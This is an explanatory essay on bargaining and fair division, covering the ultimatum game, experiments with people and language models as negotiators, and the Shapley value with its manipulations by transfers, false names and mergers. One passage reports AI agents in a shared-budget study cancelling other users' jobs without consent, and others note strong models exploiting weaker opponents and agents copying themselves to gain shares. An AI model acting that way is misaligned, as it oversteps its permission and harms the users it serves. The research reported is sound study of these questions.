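Vladimir Slepnev has argued that AI systems should be designed around fairness for this reason. In his example, an AI built by humans has to settle the fate of the universe with an alien AI that is in a stronger position. The human AI could ignore most of the strategic details. If the alien AI is taking an unfairly large share and the human AI has some way to deny it those gains, the human AI does so, even if this leaves it worse off. This is irrational against an alien AI that has already committed to demanding everything. But if everyone knew that AIs behaved like this, nobody would gain by building one that was better at making ultimatums.

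Slepnev's simplest version always refuses, although he agreed that refusing at random would work and would preserve some cooperation between agents with slightly different ideas of fairness. Neither version helps an agent that cannot hurt the other side, and both work only if the agents' ideas of fairness are reasonably close. Slepnev imagines one player who thinks that taller people should get more food and another who thinks that heavier people should. If the first player is taller and the second is heavier, each will sincerely regard the other's offer as unfair, and they will fight over the food.

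## What people and AI models do when they divide things in experiments

Refusing unfair offers works well only if both sides have similar ideas of what is fair, and people who play the ultimatum game usually do. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first experiment on the game in 1982, and many others have repeated it. According to the surveys that Araujo and Uhlig cite, proposers offer slightly more than 40% of the pie on average, and the most common offer is half. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled the results of 37 papers and found that responders refused about 16% of offers.

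Responders also care about what else the proposer could have done. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between only two ways of dividing 10 points. One always gave the proposer 8 points and the responder 2, while the other varied from game to game.

| Responder's points in the other division | Responders who accepted 2 | Proposer's expected gain from offering 2 |
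|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.9 |
| 2 (no real choice) | 82% | 6.6 |
| 0 | 91% | 7.3 |

Under Yudkowsky's policy of refusing at random, a responder would accept an offer of 2 about 62% of the time, just low enough to make the offer unprofitable when the proposer could have offered 5. People accepted it 56% of the time in that game, so a proposer did better by offering 5. When the alternative gave the responder 8, neither division was equal, but tossing a coin between them would have given each player 5 on average. If that is the fair outcome, the limit is still 62%, and people accepted more often than that, which was too often to deter the low offer. In the other two games, the proposer could not have offered more than 2, so refusing could not deter a low offer, but between 9% and 18% of responders still refused.

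### Language models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig tested six language models as both proposer and responder: GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and five open models that they could run on a laptop, namely a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 7B, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have superseded all six. The pie was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The prompts also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether its opponent was a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, starting from a blank context each time. The proposer named a division and gave its reasons, and the responder named the lowest share it would accept.

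| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns in the offers: some are close to the backward induction solution, some are close to an even split, as with people, and some give away much more than half, which economists rarely see in people. One model can show all three patterns in different settings. Llama 3.3's average offer of 44% resembles what people offer, but it offered about 92% of a $10 pie when it played for itself against another AI and about 7% when it advised a person playing against an AI.

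The size of the pie also affected some models' offers. If both players have linear utility, multiplying the pie by a thousand multiplies every payoff by a thousand and leaves the best percentage to offer unchanged. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly varied with the stakes, which fits this. Llama 3.2's average offer fell from about 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000. When DeepSeek played for itself against an AI, its offer fell from about 54% to about 6%, but it offered a person half at every pie size. Gemma's average offer rose with the stakes, mainly because it advised people to offer a larger share of larger pies.

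Judging by their stated reasons, many models made high offers mainly to avoid a refusal. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 of $10 and offer an AI the other $9. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this generosity comes from training models to be helpful and polite, but they did not test that explanation. They also warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer. Some of the reasoning was wrong. Some models called the game zero-sum, although a refusal costs both players money, and others recommended tit-for-tat in a game with only one round.

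To estimate how much money the proposers gave up, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts 25% or more. For an AI responder, they used the model's own average minimum in the same setting. The proposer then earns the most by offering exactly the minimum, and earns nothing by offering less. When the models played for themselves against an AI, GPT-5 mini gave up 8% of what it could have earned, while Llama 3.3, which offered nearly all the money, gave up 96%.

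A proposer can forgo much of its possible payoff either by offering more than the responder requires or by offering too little to be accepted. GPT-5 mini gave up 60% against people because its offers were too low. They averaged less than a fifth of the pie, and many fell below the assumed minimum. DeepSeek gave up everything when it advised a person playing against an AI. It recommended offering about 10%, although its own minimum when responding to a person ranged from about 27% of a $10 pie to about 13% of a $10,000 pie.

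The measure is also very sensitive near zero. When GPT-5 mini advised a person against an AI, its calculated loss was 96%, although its offers and its minimum both averaged less than 1% of the pie. A real opponent might well have accepted the few cents. But the comparison with people is more worrying for anyone who would let a model negotiate, because real people do refuse offers of a few percent.

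### How much the prompt decides

In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) prompted models with five different personalities, from someone who puts fairness ahead of personal gain to someone who ruthlessly exploits others. They tested 17 open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and DeepSeek, most of them small and all now superseded. The models had to divide €40. A proposer could offer €20 or €8, and a responder had to accept or refuse an offer of €8.

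The share of proposers that offered half fell from 91% with the kindest personality to 17% with the most selfish one. People with more selfish personalities are also less likely to offer half, but the share fell about a third more steeply among the models. As responders, the models accepted €8 between 75% and 92% of the time, so a proposer that offered €8 and kept €32 would earn between €24 and €29 on average, compared with €20 from a fair offer. The models would have had to refuse €8 more than 37% of the time to make the fair offer more profitable.

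*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) repeats a question that the economist John Horton raised in 2023 about what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. The behaviour is fairly good evidence of how the same model will bargain under a similar prompt, which matters to people who delegate a negotiation and to anyone who might exploit their delegate. But it is poor evidence of what the model would do with resources if it had a goal of its own, because the models divide hypothetical money, usually for someone else or in a role that the prompt assigns. A model that keeps 99% of the money may just be doing the task well as it understands it, and giving 92% away doesn't show that a model has no use for money. Ferraz and colleagues therefore treat their results as regularities that the prompts produce, not as signs of genuine motives.

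The results are therefore weak evidence about agents such as A, B and C, which are designed to have linear goals. An agent that wanted paperclips could use whatever bargaining style got it the most paperclips, including a polite one.

### Trading with private values

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trading game that is closer to the situation of A, B and C because its payoffs are linear, meaning that a player's tenth chip of a colour is worth as much as the first. Three players each start with 10 chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and players can use them as money. For every other colour, each player draws a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, a sale at any price in between leaves both better off and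 gives them $0.70 of surplus to divide.

The players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all. Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people, who earned real money from their gains, then replayed the same games with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two long-superseded models from May 2024. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that starts with the known range of values, rules out those that the other players' decisions contradict, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. For comparison, they calculated the largest total gain that any allocation could achieve without leaving any player worse off than at the start.

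The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% of that maximum, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people reached 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached between 42% and 45% across the versions. Asking the models to generate several proposals and pick the best one did not help much.

GPT-4o and the human players earned similar totals but traded differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. The models also proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

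The greediest proposals led to the largest total because a refusal here uses up only one turn, while in the ultimatum game it loses the whole pie. The Bayesian agents also learned something about the others' values from each refusal. The language models, by contrast, committed chips to early trades and then lacked the chips for better ones. In one example, a player swaps nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80, but then can't take the next offer, a swap of ten for ten that would have gained $2.00.

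Every group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show which kind would exploit another. GPT-4o lost little overall by being generous because its partners were generous too. Qian and colleagues expect such a model to concede too much against a tougher opponent, but they did not test this. The Bayesian agent also had the advantage of being written for this particular game.

### Stronger models, leverage and delay

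*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* matches models of unequal capability. In more than 5,000 games, over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties and allocated a public budget, in groups of up to ten. More capable models increased the total gain from agreement and took more of it from weaker opponents. Some of the strongest models already exploited opponents instead of playing fairly. Gaps in capability mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two, so the structure of a negotiation can partly protect a weaker party.

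*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), by contrast, compared four models with human negotiators and found that better models did not negotiate better. Four models are too few to establish a trend, so the larger study carries more weight on this question. But the smaller study has a result that bears directly on Nash's solution, which gives a party a larger share the better it would do without a deal. In six of the study's scenarios, one side had more power than the other. People adapted to the situation, while the models started near one end of the range of possible agreements and stayed fixed on a target, however much leverage they had.

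Delay can also give a player leverage. Suppose two players alternate offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of what a player gets by a factor δ below 1. In the standard theory, if both have the same δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie. This is about 53% when δ is 0.9, and it approaches half as δ approaches 1. If the factors differ, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's factor and δ₂ is the other player's. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, the proposer gets about 71%, because waiting hurts the other player more.

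*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models as buyers and sellers of supply contracts under this kind of pressure. How often a model behaved irrationally depended on its capability, while the pattern of surplus varied with the company that made it. A second version dropped every reference to patience and time pressure from the prompts but kept a limit of ten rounds, with nothing for either side if they failed to agree. Comparing the versions can help separate bargaining skill from a reaction to the word "patience", but it can't isolate the effect of delay because the instructions and payoff formula also changed.

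Anyone choosing a model to negotiate for them has to consider which model the other side will choose. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model as a move in a larger game and look for that game's equilibria in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. A model that does well against opponents that concede easily might do badly against a copy of itself, so average scores against a fixed set of opponents are not enough to identify the best model to choose.

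### One shared budget, many agents

People are already starting to send their own agents to use the same calendars, budgets and computers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every setting. The developers have since released successors, but these five are far more recent than the models in the ultimatum and chip-trading experiments.

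In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers asked their agents to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use. In one scenario, four researchers wanted a total of 288 million tokens but had only 100 million to share. The agents could message each other and could cancel or shrink any job, including those of other researchers. Some jobs had 40 equally valuable pieces, so their value was linear in the work completed. Others had diminishing returns, or had two equally valuable stages that had to be done in order.

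Paliskara and colleagues scored each group by the total value of its completed jobs, as a share of the best achievable total. Teams of Opus 5 agents reached 30%, compared with 64% for an Opus 5 coordinator. Sonnet 5 teams reached 12%, compared with 32% for a Sonnet 5 coordinator. When teams couldn't exchange messages, Opus 5 reached 7% and Sonnet 5 reached 2%.

Part of such a gap could come from disagreement about what makes a division good. The score adds up value across users, so it favours spending the budget on the most important jobs, and an even split could score badly even if every user thought it fair. The agents also had to infer the jobs' importance from what their users told them. But a preference for equal splits can't explain why so many agents did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% and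 25% did. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shut down other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Opus 5 also spread results across users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, since cancelling a job frees tokens for more valuable ones, but a user whose job was cancelled would probably judge the outcome differently. Another model decided whether each cancellation had consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

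A shared rule for setting priorities solved much of the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams with 4 or 8 users did better than the coordinator. In a related setting, four users wanted to get their code into a shared project before a deadline. Opus 5 agents that knew the project manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. This fits the theory of bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness, in which a common standard prevents losses from disagreement.

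In another setting, groups of users ordered food or booked a trip together, for example by splitting the price of lodging. One user made a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others could pay less. A coordinator met the request about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that completed the order, but often that agent had committed before the message appeared in its context. When researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams met the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

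Agents can also waste a resource by thinking too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose between services that could together complete at most eight tasks. If all nine chose at random with the same optimal probability, they would complete 7.40 tasks on average. Groups of five different models left capacity unused even after seeing a shared record of successes.

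For four of the models, the experimenters then gave each agent a number along with the record. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others they got different ones. Taken across all groups, the numbers and prompts were the same in both conditions. With two of the models, Sol and Gemini, the agents also chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions. Still, the groups with different numbers did markedly better, apparently because the agents no longer all crowded into one service or avoided it together. Copies of one model may agree easily on what is fair and still need some way to take different roles.

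### Models facing threats

A low offer in the ultimatum game leaves the responder no worse off than before the game started. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) put models in 101 scenarios where a refusal could make things worse. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory and threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours if he refuses. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

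In preliminary tests, some models never gave in. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, and some strong models gave in to these about as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rarely make pointless threats in the text that models learn from, so when someone in a story threatens to bake a very salty loaf of bread, the target usually has a reason to mind.

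The experimenters wanted to study something else, so they rewrote the prompts until the models' responses varied and pointless threats mostly failed. The rates in the main experiment therefore don't measure how these models would respond by default. The preliminary tests still reveal a weakness that ultimatum games can't detect. Refusing at random deters a threat only if the target has some idea of what the threatener would gain and lose, and a model that pays to prevent pineapple pizzas isn't even checking what it would lose itself.

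## The Shapley value: dividing among three or more by contribution

When two parties fail to agree, each has to manage alone, but among three or more, some can still make a deal without the rest. A party's bargaining position therefore depends partly on which of these smaller deals it can make. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, accounts for all these smaller deals when dividing the total.

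A coalition is any group of the parties, from a single party to all of them. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total its members can get by working together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines worth as what the coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do.

Suppose again that A, B and C would have 30 units each on their own and can turn their 90 units into 108 by pooling everything. This time, A's machinery works well with B's and slightly less well with C's, while B's and C's don't help each other. Without the third party, A and B can make 68 units, A and C can make 64, and B and C can make only 60. Nash's solution still gives each party 36, because it doesn't depend on what each pair can make.

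The Shapley value gives each party its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. A party's marginal contribution in a given order is the amount its arrival adds to the total.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 38 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 44 | 34 |
| B, A, C | 38 | 30 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 48 | 30 | 30 |
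| C, A, B | 34 | 44 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 48 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 38 | 36 | 34 |

As a formula, with n parties, party i's value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three parties it is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/3 for arriving last, and 1/6 for arriving just after one particular other party.

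Deals that the parties never make still affect their Shapley shares. If A and B could make 74 units without C, and all three together could still make only 108, A and B would each get 1 unit more and C would get 2 less. Nash's solution would still give each party 36. With only two parties, no such side deals are possible, and both solutions give each party what it could get alone plus half the surplus.

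### What the four axioms require

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, which Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, restate as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full group. This assumes that the parties do reach an agreement, so it leaves no room for destroying part of the pie to deter unfair demands.
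- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. Anything that v doesn't record, such as need or patience, can't make a difference.
- Null player: a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, however much it could do with a share.
- Additivity: if the same parties have two totals to divide, each party's share of the combined total is the sum of its shares of the two. Nobody can ask for more of one because it did badly in the other.

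Additivity lets us break a problem into simple pieces. In the example, each party can make 30 units alone. A and B together make 8 more than they would separately, and A and C make 4 more. That accounts for 102 of the 108 units, and the last 6 require all three parties. The parties that produce each piece are interchangeable and the others add nothing to it, so the first three axioms require an equal split among its producers. A therefore gets 30 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 38. Every problem can be broken up this way, though some pieces can be negative, so the axioms determine the shares uniquely.

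Basteck and Huettner think additivity has less moral appeal than the other three. It is easier to accept for linear agents than for most people, because a linear agent values each unit equally no matter what it has won elsewhere. But a group that wanted to even out its members' luck across several deals would have to reject it.

### Pooling mass in a black hole

In 2009 Wei Dai illustrated the Shapley value with a civilisation that wants to get as much use as possible out of its matter. Every useful activity produces entropy, a measure of disorder, which the civilisation has to put somewhere. The entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so the owners of matter can do more in total by pooling it into one large black hole than by making several small ones. In suitable units, a mass of M provides M² of negentropy, which here means the room left for producing entropy.

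Alice owns 3 units of mass and Bob owns 2. They could get 9 and 4 separately, or 25 together. If Alice joins first, she adds 9 and Bob adds 16. If Bob joins first, he adds 4 and Alice adds 21. On average Alice adds 15 and Bob adds 10.

Those shares are proportional to the masses, as they would be with any number of owners. The square of the total mass M is the sum of the owners' squared masses, plus 2mᵢmⱼ for every pair of owners i and j. The Shapley value splits each pair's term equally, so owner i gets mᵢ² plus mᵢmⱼ for every other owner j, which adds up to mᵢM.

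The match depends on the square. If negentropy grew as the cube of mass, Alice and Bob could get 27 and 8 alone and 125 together. Half of the surplus of 90 would go to each, for shares of 72 and 53, while proportional division would give them 75 and 50. To see when the rules agree, let u(x) be what a mass x yields, with u(0) = 0, and let the two owners have masses a and b. The difference between their Shapley values is u(a) − u(b), so the rules agree only if

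u(a) − u(b) = u(a + b) × (a − b)/(a + b).

Differentiating both sides with respect to b at b = 0 gives u′(a) = 2u(a)/a − u′(0). The solutions are u(x) = c₁x + c₂x², so the rules agree for all masses only when the yield is linear, quadratic or a sum of the two.

One argument for giving Alice 72 and Bob 53 is that each owner would lose 45 if the other left, since Alice would drop to 27 and Bob to 8. Under proportional division, Alice would lose 48 and Bob 42. The Shapley value is the only efficient rule that always makes these losses equal for every pair, including within every smaller group.

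### Pure division: consent, ownership and competition

If pooling produces nothing extra, a party can contribute only what it already controls or its permission to use the resource. Suppose nobody can use any of the 90 units unless all three parties consent. The full group is then worth 90 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Whoever joins last adds all 90, and each party joins last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 30. With n parties, each gets 1/n of the total.

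Now suppose that A holds 50 units, B holds 30 and C holds 10, and each can use its own without asking. Each party adds exactly its own holdings in every order, so each keeps them. C gets 30 units if everyone has a veto and 10 if nobody does. The Shapley value doesn't determine which of these situations the parties are in, and the difference matters far more to C than the averaging does.

Competition between parties produces shares in between. Suppose that A can unlock the 90 units with help from either B or C, while B and C can unlock nothing without A. A adds 90 unless it joins first, which leaves four of the six possible orders, so it gets 60. B adds 90 only in the order A, B, C, so it gets 15, and C likewise gets 15.

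This division is unstable because A and B could leave C out and take all 90 units, while the Shapley value gives them only 75 in total. It therefore lies outside the core, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least as much as it could get on its own. The only division in the core gives A all 90 units, because B and C keep undercutting each other.

In reply, B and C could stop undercutting each other. Shapley made this point about a market in gloves, where a matched pair is worth $1 and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, each right glove's owner gets about 17 cents, the same one-sixth share as B and C. Under perfect competition they would get nothing. But when one side has slightly too many gloves, its members can agree to hold some back, so that the other side has too many instead. The Shapley value gives this possibility some weight, but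 less as the market grows. With 4 left gloves and 8 right ones, each right glove's owner gets about 10 cents.

Venkatesh's *The Shapley Value, or How to Split a Bill* cautions that the calculation treats every participant as equally irreplaceable, which participants in a real market usually aren't. The calculation does account for replacements that are among the players. B gets only 15 units here because C could take its place. But if someone left C off the list of players while C was still available for hire, the calculation would give B 45.

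### A final offer that puts the proposer at risk

The Shapley value describes a division without explaining why self-interested parties would arrive at it. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) gives a bargaining procedure that leads to this division. One party, chosen at random, proposes a division, and the others accept or refuse in turn. If anyone refuses, then with probability ρ everyone stays and a new proposer is chosen at random. With probability 1 − ρ, the proposer has to leave with nothing, and the rest continue without it.

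In the example with a total of 108, we first assume that a refused proposer always leaves. If A left, B and C would divide 60 units and expect 30 each, so A can offer them 30 each and keep 48. If B left, A and C would divide 64 units and expect 32 each, so B offers them 32 each and keeps 44. If C left, A and B would expect 34 each, so C offers them 34 each and keeps 40.

| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
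|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 32 | 44 | 32 |
| C | 34 | 34 | 40 |
| Average | 38 | 36 | 34 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014), in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*, explain that each proposer can give the others an ultimatum: if they refuse, they may lose what the proposer would have added. With two parties that can get nothing alone, this is the ultimatum game with a coin toss to decide who proposes. Under backward induction, the proposer takes everything, so each party expects half before the toss.

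Changing ρ changes the offers but not the averages. If a refusal leads to exclusion only 10% of the time, A has to offer B 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 30 = 35.4 units and C 33.6 units, which leaves A with 39. As exclusion becomes rarer, every proposer's offer approaches the Shapley value, and it matters less who makes the offer.

The result depends on who leaves after a refusal. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López describe a variant, also due to Hart and Mas-Colell, in which one of the other parties leaves instead of the proposer. The expected shares are then equal, however much each party contributes. Impatience also makes the shares more equal. Suppose a refusal excludes the proposer a quarter of the time and each round of delay cuts the value of any payoff by 20%. A, B and C then expect 37, 36 and 35 units, halfway between the Shapley values and an equal split. If delay still cuts payoffs by 20% but exclusion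 becomes very rare, the expected shares approach 36 each. The parties then have little reason to fear losing the proposer's contribution, so they decide mainly by the lost time, which reduces all their payoffs by the same percentage.

An excluded proposer gets nothing, which may seem harsh when A, for example, had 30 units of its own. In a procedure by Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, the parties first bid for the right to propose, and a refused proposer leaves with what it can make alone. This procedure also produces the Shapley value.

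In both procedures the parties reason backwards and accept any offer at least as good as what they expect after a refusal. A party that refused low offers at random, as Yudkowsky recommends, would invalidate this calculation. But it would have less reason to refuse them here than in the ultimatum game, because everyone had the same chance to propose.

Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure also leads to Nash's solution when only the full group can achieve anything, even if the parties' utilities aren't linear. The same kind of bargaining can therefore produce both the Shapley value and Nash's solution, which differ when smaller coalitions can achieve something on their own.

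### One item that nobody can split

A different kind of offer also leads to Shapley values. In *Divide-and-Choose Games and the Shapley Value* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2026), several parties have equal claims to one indivisible item, such as a machine, and the party that takes it pays the others. Suppose the machine is worth 18 units to A, 12 to B and 6 to C.

The parties take turns proposing in a fixed order. The proposer offers the others a payment, split equally among them, in return for their claims. If they all accept, the proposer takes the machine and pays. If anyone refuses, the proposer and everyone who accepted each leave with one of those equal shares, paid by whoever ends up with the machine. Van Essen and Wooders assume that at every stage each party plays to secure its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

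If C proposes first, it offers A and B 2 units each. C is then equally well off whether it gets the machine for 4 or leaves with 2. A and B refuse, so C leaves with 2. B goes next and expects whoever gets the machine to owe C those 2 units, so the machine is effectively worth 10 to B. B offers A half of that, 5 units. A refuses, takes the machine, pays 2 + 5 and is left with 11. The payoffs of 11, 5 and 2 are the Shapley values if each coalition's worth is the highest value that any of its members puts on the machine.

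The order of proposers can change the result greatly. If A goes first, it offers 12 units, the others accept, and all three end up with 6. This division is the Shapley value of a different game, in which B and C could each sell the machine to A for its full worth of 18. Van Essen and Wooders prove that every order of proposers yields the Shapley value of some game of this type. In these games, the parties are grouped into networks, and each coalition can sell to anyone in its members' networks.

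Divide-and-choose is an old procedure that many people regard as fair, so this correspondence gives the Shapley value some support from outside its axioms. However, it holds only for a single item and equal claims, and it doesn't determine which order the parties should use. C, which values the machine least, would get 2 units under one order and 6 under another.

### Moving resources before the talks

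If three owners pool mass and the yield is the cube of the total mass, two of them can gain by moving mass between themselves first. Suppose Alice has 3 units, Bob 2 and Eve 1. Together they get 216, and their Shapley values are 102, 74 and 40. If Alice gives Eve 1 unit beforehand, each has 2 units and gets 72. Alice and Eve now have 144 between them instead of 142, so Alice can ask Eve for a payment that leaves them both better off. Bob gets 2 less, although he took no part in the transfer.

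Proportional division prevents this, because Alice and Eve get 4/6 of the total however they share their 4 units. Other rules that look fair don't prevent it. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives an example in which a bankrupt firm has $6 left and owes three creditors $1, $3 and $3. A rule that pays everyone as equally as possible, but never more than they are owed, gives them $1, $2.50 and $2.50. If the second creditor moves $1 of its claim to the first, the claims become $2, $2 and $3, and everyone gets $2. The first two creditors now have $4 between them instead of $3.50.

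Ju and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, a rule resists such transfers only if each party's share is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on how the holdings are distributed and a part proportional to its own holdings. If a party with no holdings must get nothing, the only such rule is proportional division.

The Shapley value does resist a narrower kind of manipulation. Basteck and Huettner consider a company that scores three kinds of advert by the customers they bring in: search, display and email. Suppose the managers of search and email take 12 customers that the two won together and credit them to email alone. Email's score then rises by 12 on its own and by 12 in combination with display. Display still adds as much to every coalition as before, so the Shapley value gives search and email the same combined share. If the managers could raise email's score on its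 own by 12 without raising its score with display, display would seem to add less, and the combined share of search and email would rise by 2.

Alice's gift to Eve belongs with the second case because it changes what Bob adds. Before the gift, Bob would add 98 to Alice's mass alone and 26 to Eve's alone. Afterwards, he would add 56 to either. His average contribution is lower, so a defender of the Shapley value can say that the rule measures it correctly. Bob could prevent the loss only by insisting that the division be based on the original holdings. Basteck and Huettner also prove that, with three or more parties, equal division is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and immune to every reallocation within a group that doesn't change the worth of that group, of any larger group containing it, or of any group made up entirely of outsiders. Adopting equal division would require giving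 up the null player axiom.

Proportional division is also difficult, because someone has to decide what the shares should be proportional to. Under the original square law, splitting 25 in proportion to mass gives Alice 15, but splitting it in proportion to what each party could get alone, 9 and 4, gives her about 17.3. The choice is harder if one party brings energy and another brings machinery, because the two have no common scale.

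The Shapley value can supply one if the players are small pieces of the resource rather than their owners. In the cubic example with two owners, the five units of mass are interchangeable, so each is assigned 25 of the 125, and Alice gets 75 for her three. In this sense, proportional division is the Shapley value among units of mass. Shapley applied the same idea to farmers who pool land and labour, where output is proportional to the fraction of the land in use and rises with labour along some curve. When each farmer is small, the value divides part of the crop in proportion to land and the rest in proportion to labour. The fraction divided by land equals the area under the labour curve divided by the area of the rectangle that just contains it. If output grows with the square root of labour, this fraction is two thirds, and a farmer with 10% of the land and 40% of the labour would get 20%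 of the crop.

### Copies and mergers

Under some rules, a software agent can increase its share by copying itself. Suppose that 90 units require the consent of A, B and C, so each gets a third. If A copies itself and the copy's consent is also required, each of the four parties gets a quarter. A and its copy want the same thing, so A effectively gets half. In general, if one of n parties becomes k parties, it gets k/(n + k − 1) of the total. With ten identities, A would get 83%. If B and C made as many copies as A, each agent would again get a third, but all three would have used resources to make the copies.

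Economists call this false-name manipulation. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues show in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* that other symmetric rules don't prevent it. In their example, the agents need three skills to produce anything, and one agent has one skill while another has the other two. Any rule that divides the whole total and treats interchangeable parties alike must give each agent half. If the second agent registers its two skills under separate names, the rule must give each of the three names a third, so that agent gets two thirds. Nash's equal split of the surplus fails in the same way.

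A rule can avoid rewarding an agent for splitting into two if it doesn't hand out everything. The Banzhaf value averages a party's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the others, weighting each coalition equally. Two parties that need each other get half each. If one of them splits into two and all three parties are needed, each gets a quarter. The agent that split still gets half in total, but a quarter of the resource goes to nobody.

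The cost of copies also limits the gain. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, calculate that when one of n agents has k identities and adds another, its share rises by (n − 1)/[(n + k − 1)(n + k)]. If A, B and C divide 90 units, A's first extra identity brings it 15 units, the second 9, the third 6 and the fourth about 4.3. If each extra identity costs 5 units, A stops after three and nets 45 units instead of 30. This cost offers little protection against a program that can run copies almost for free.

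Agents gain by copying themselves when the parties need each other, but by merging when they compete. B and C, who could each help A unlock the 90 units, had 15 each. If they merge, A needs the merged agent, so the two split the total equally, and B and C have 45 between them instead of 30. The Shapley value therefore gives agents with the same goal a reason to appear as many parties in some negotiations and as one in others.

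Yokoo and colleagues suggest dividing the total among skills or resources and giving each agent the shares of those it declares. The names under which agents declare them then make no difference, so agents gain nothing by splitting or merging. An agent can still gain by hiding a skill or resource. Suppose one agent has a skill that everyone needs, and another has two skills that can replace each other. The two replaceable skills earn a sixth of the total each, or a third together. If their owner hides one, the other becomes essential and earns half. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) proposes a modified value intended to withstand these manipulations.

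Burnat and Davidson propose identifying which identities belong together, merging them into clusters and computing the shares among the clusters. They developed this method for markets where people sell data for training AI models and can inflate their payment by submitting duplicates under several names. In their tests on artificial data, duplicates and near-duplicates raised a cheating seller's payment to 1.74 times the honest level under the ordinary Shapley value. With clustering, the payment was 0.96 times the honest level, so cheating no longer paid. The method works less well when a seller divides one dataset into pieces that don't overlap, because nothing in the pieces shows that they have the same owner. It then needs other evidence, such as links between accounts.

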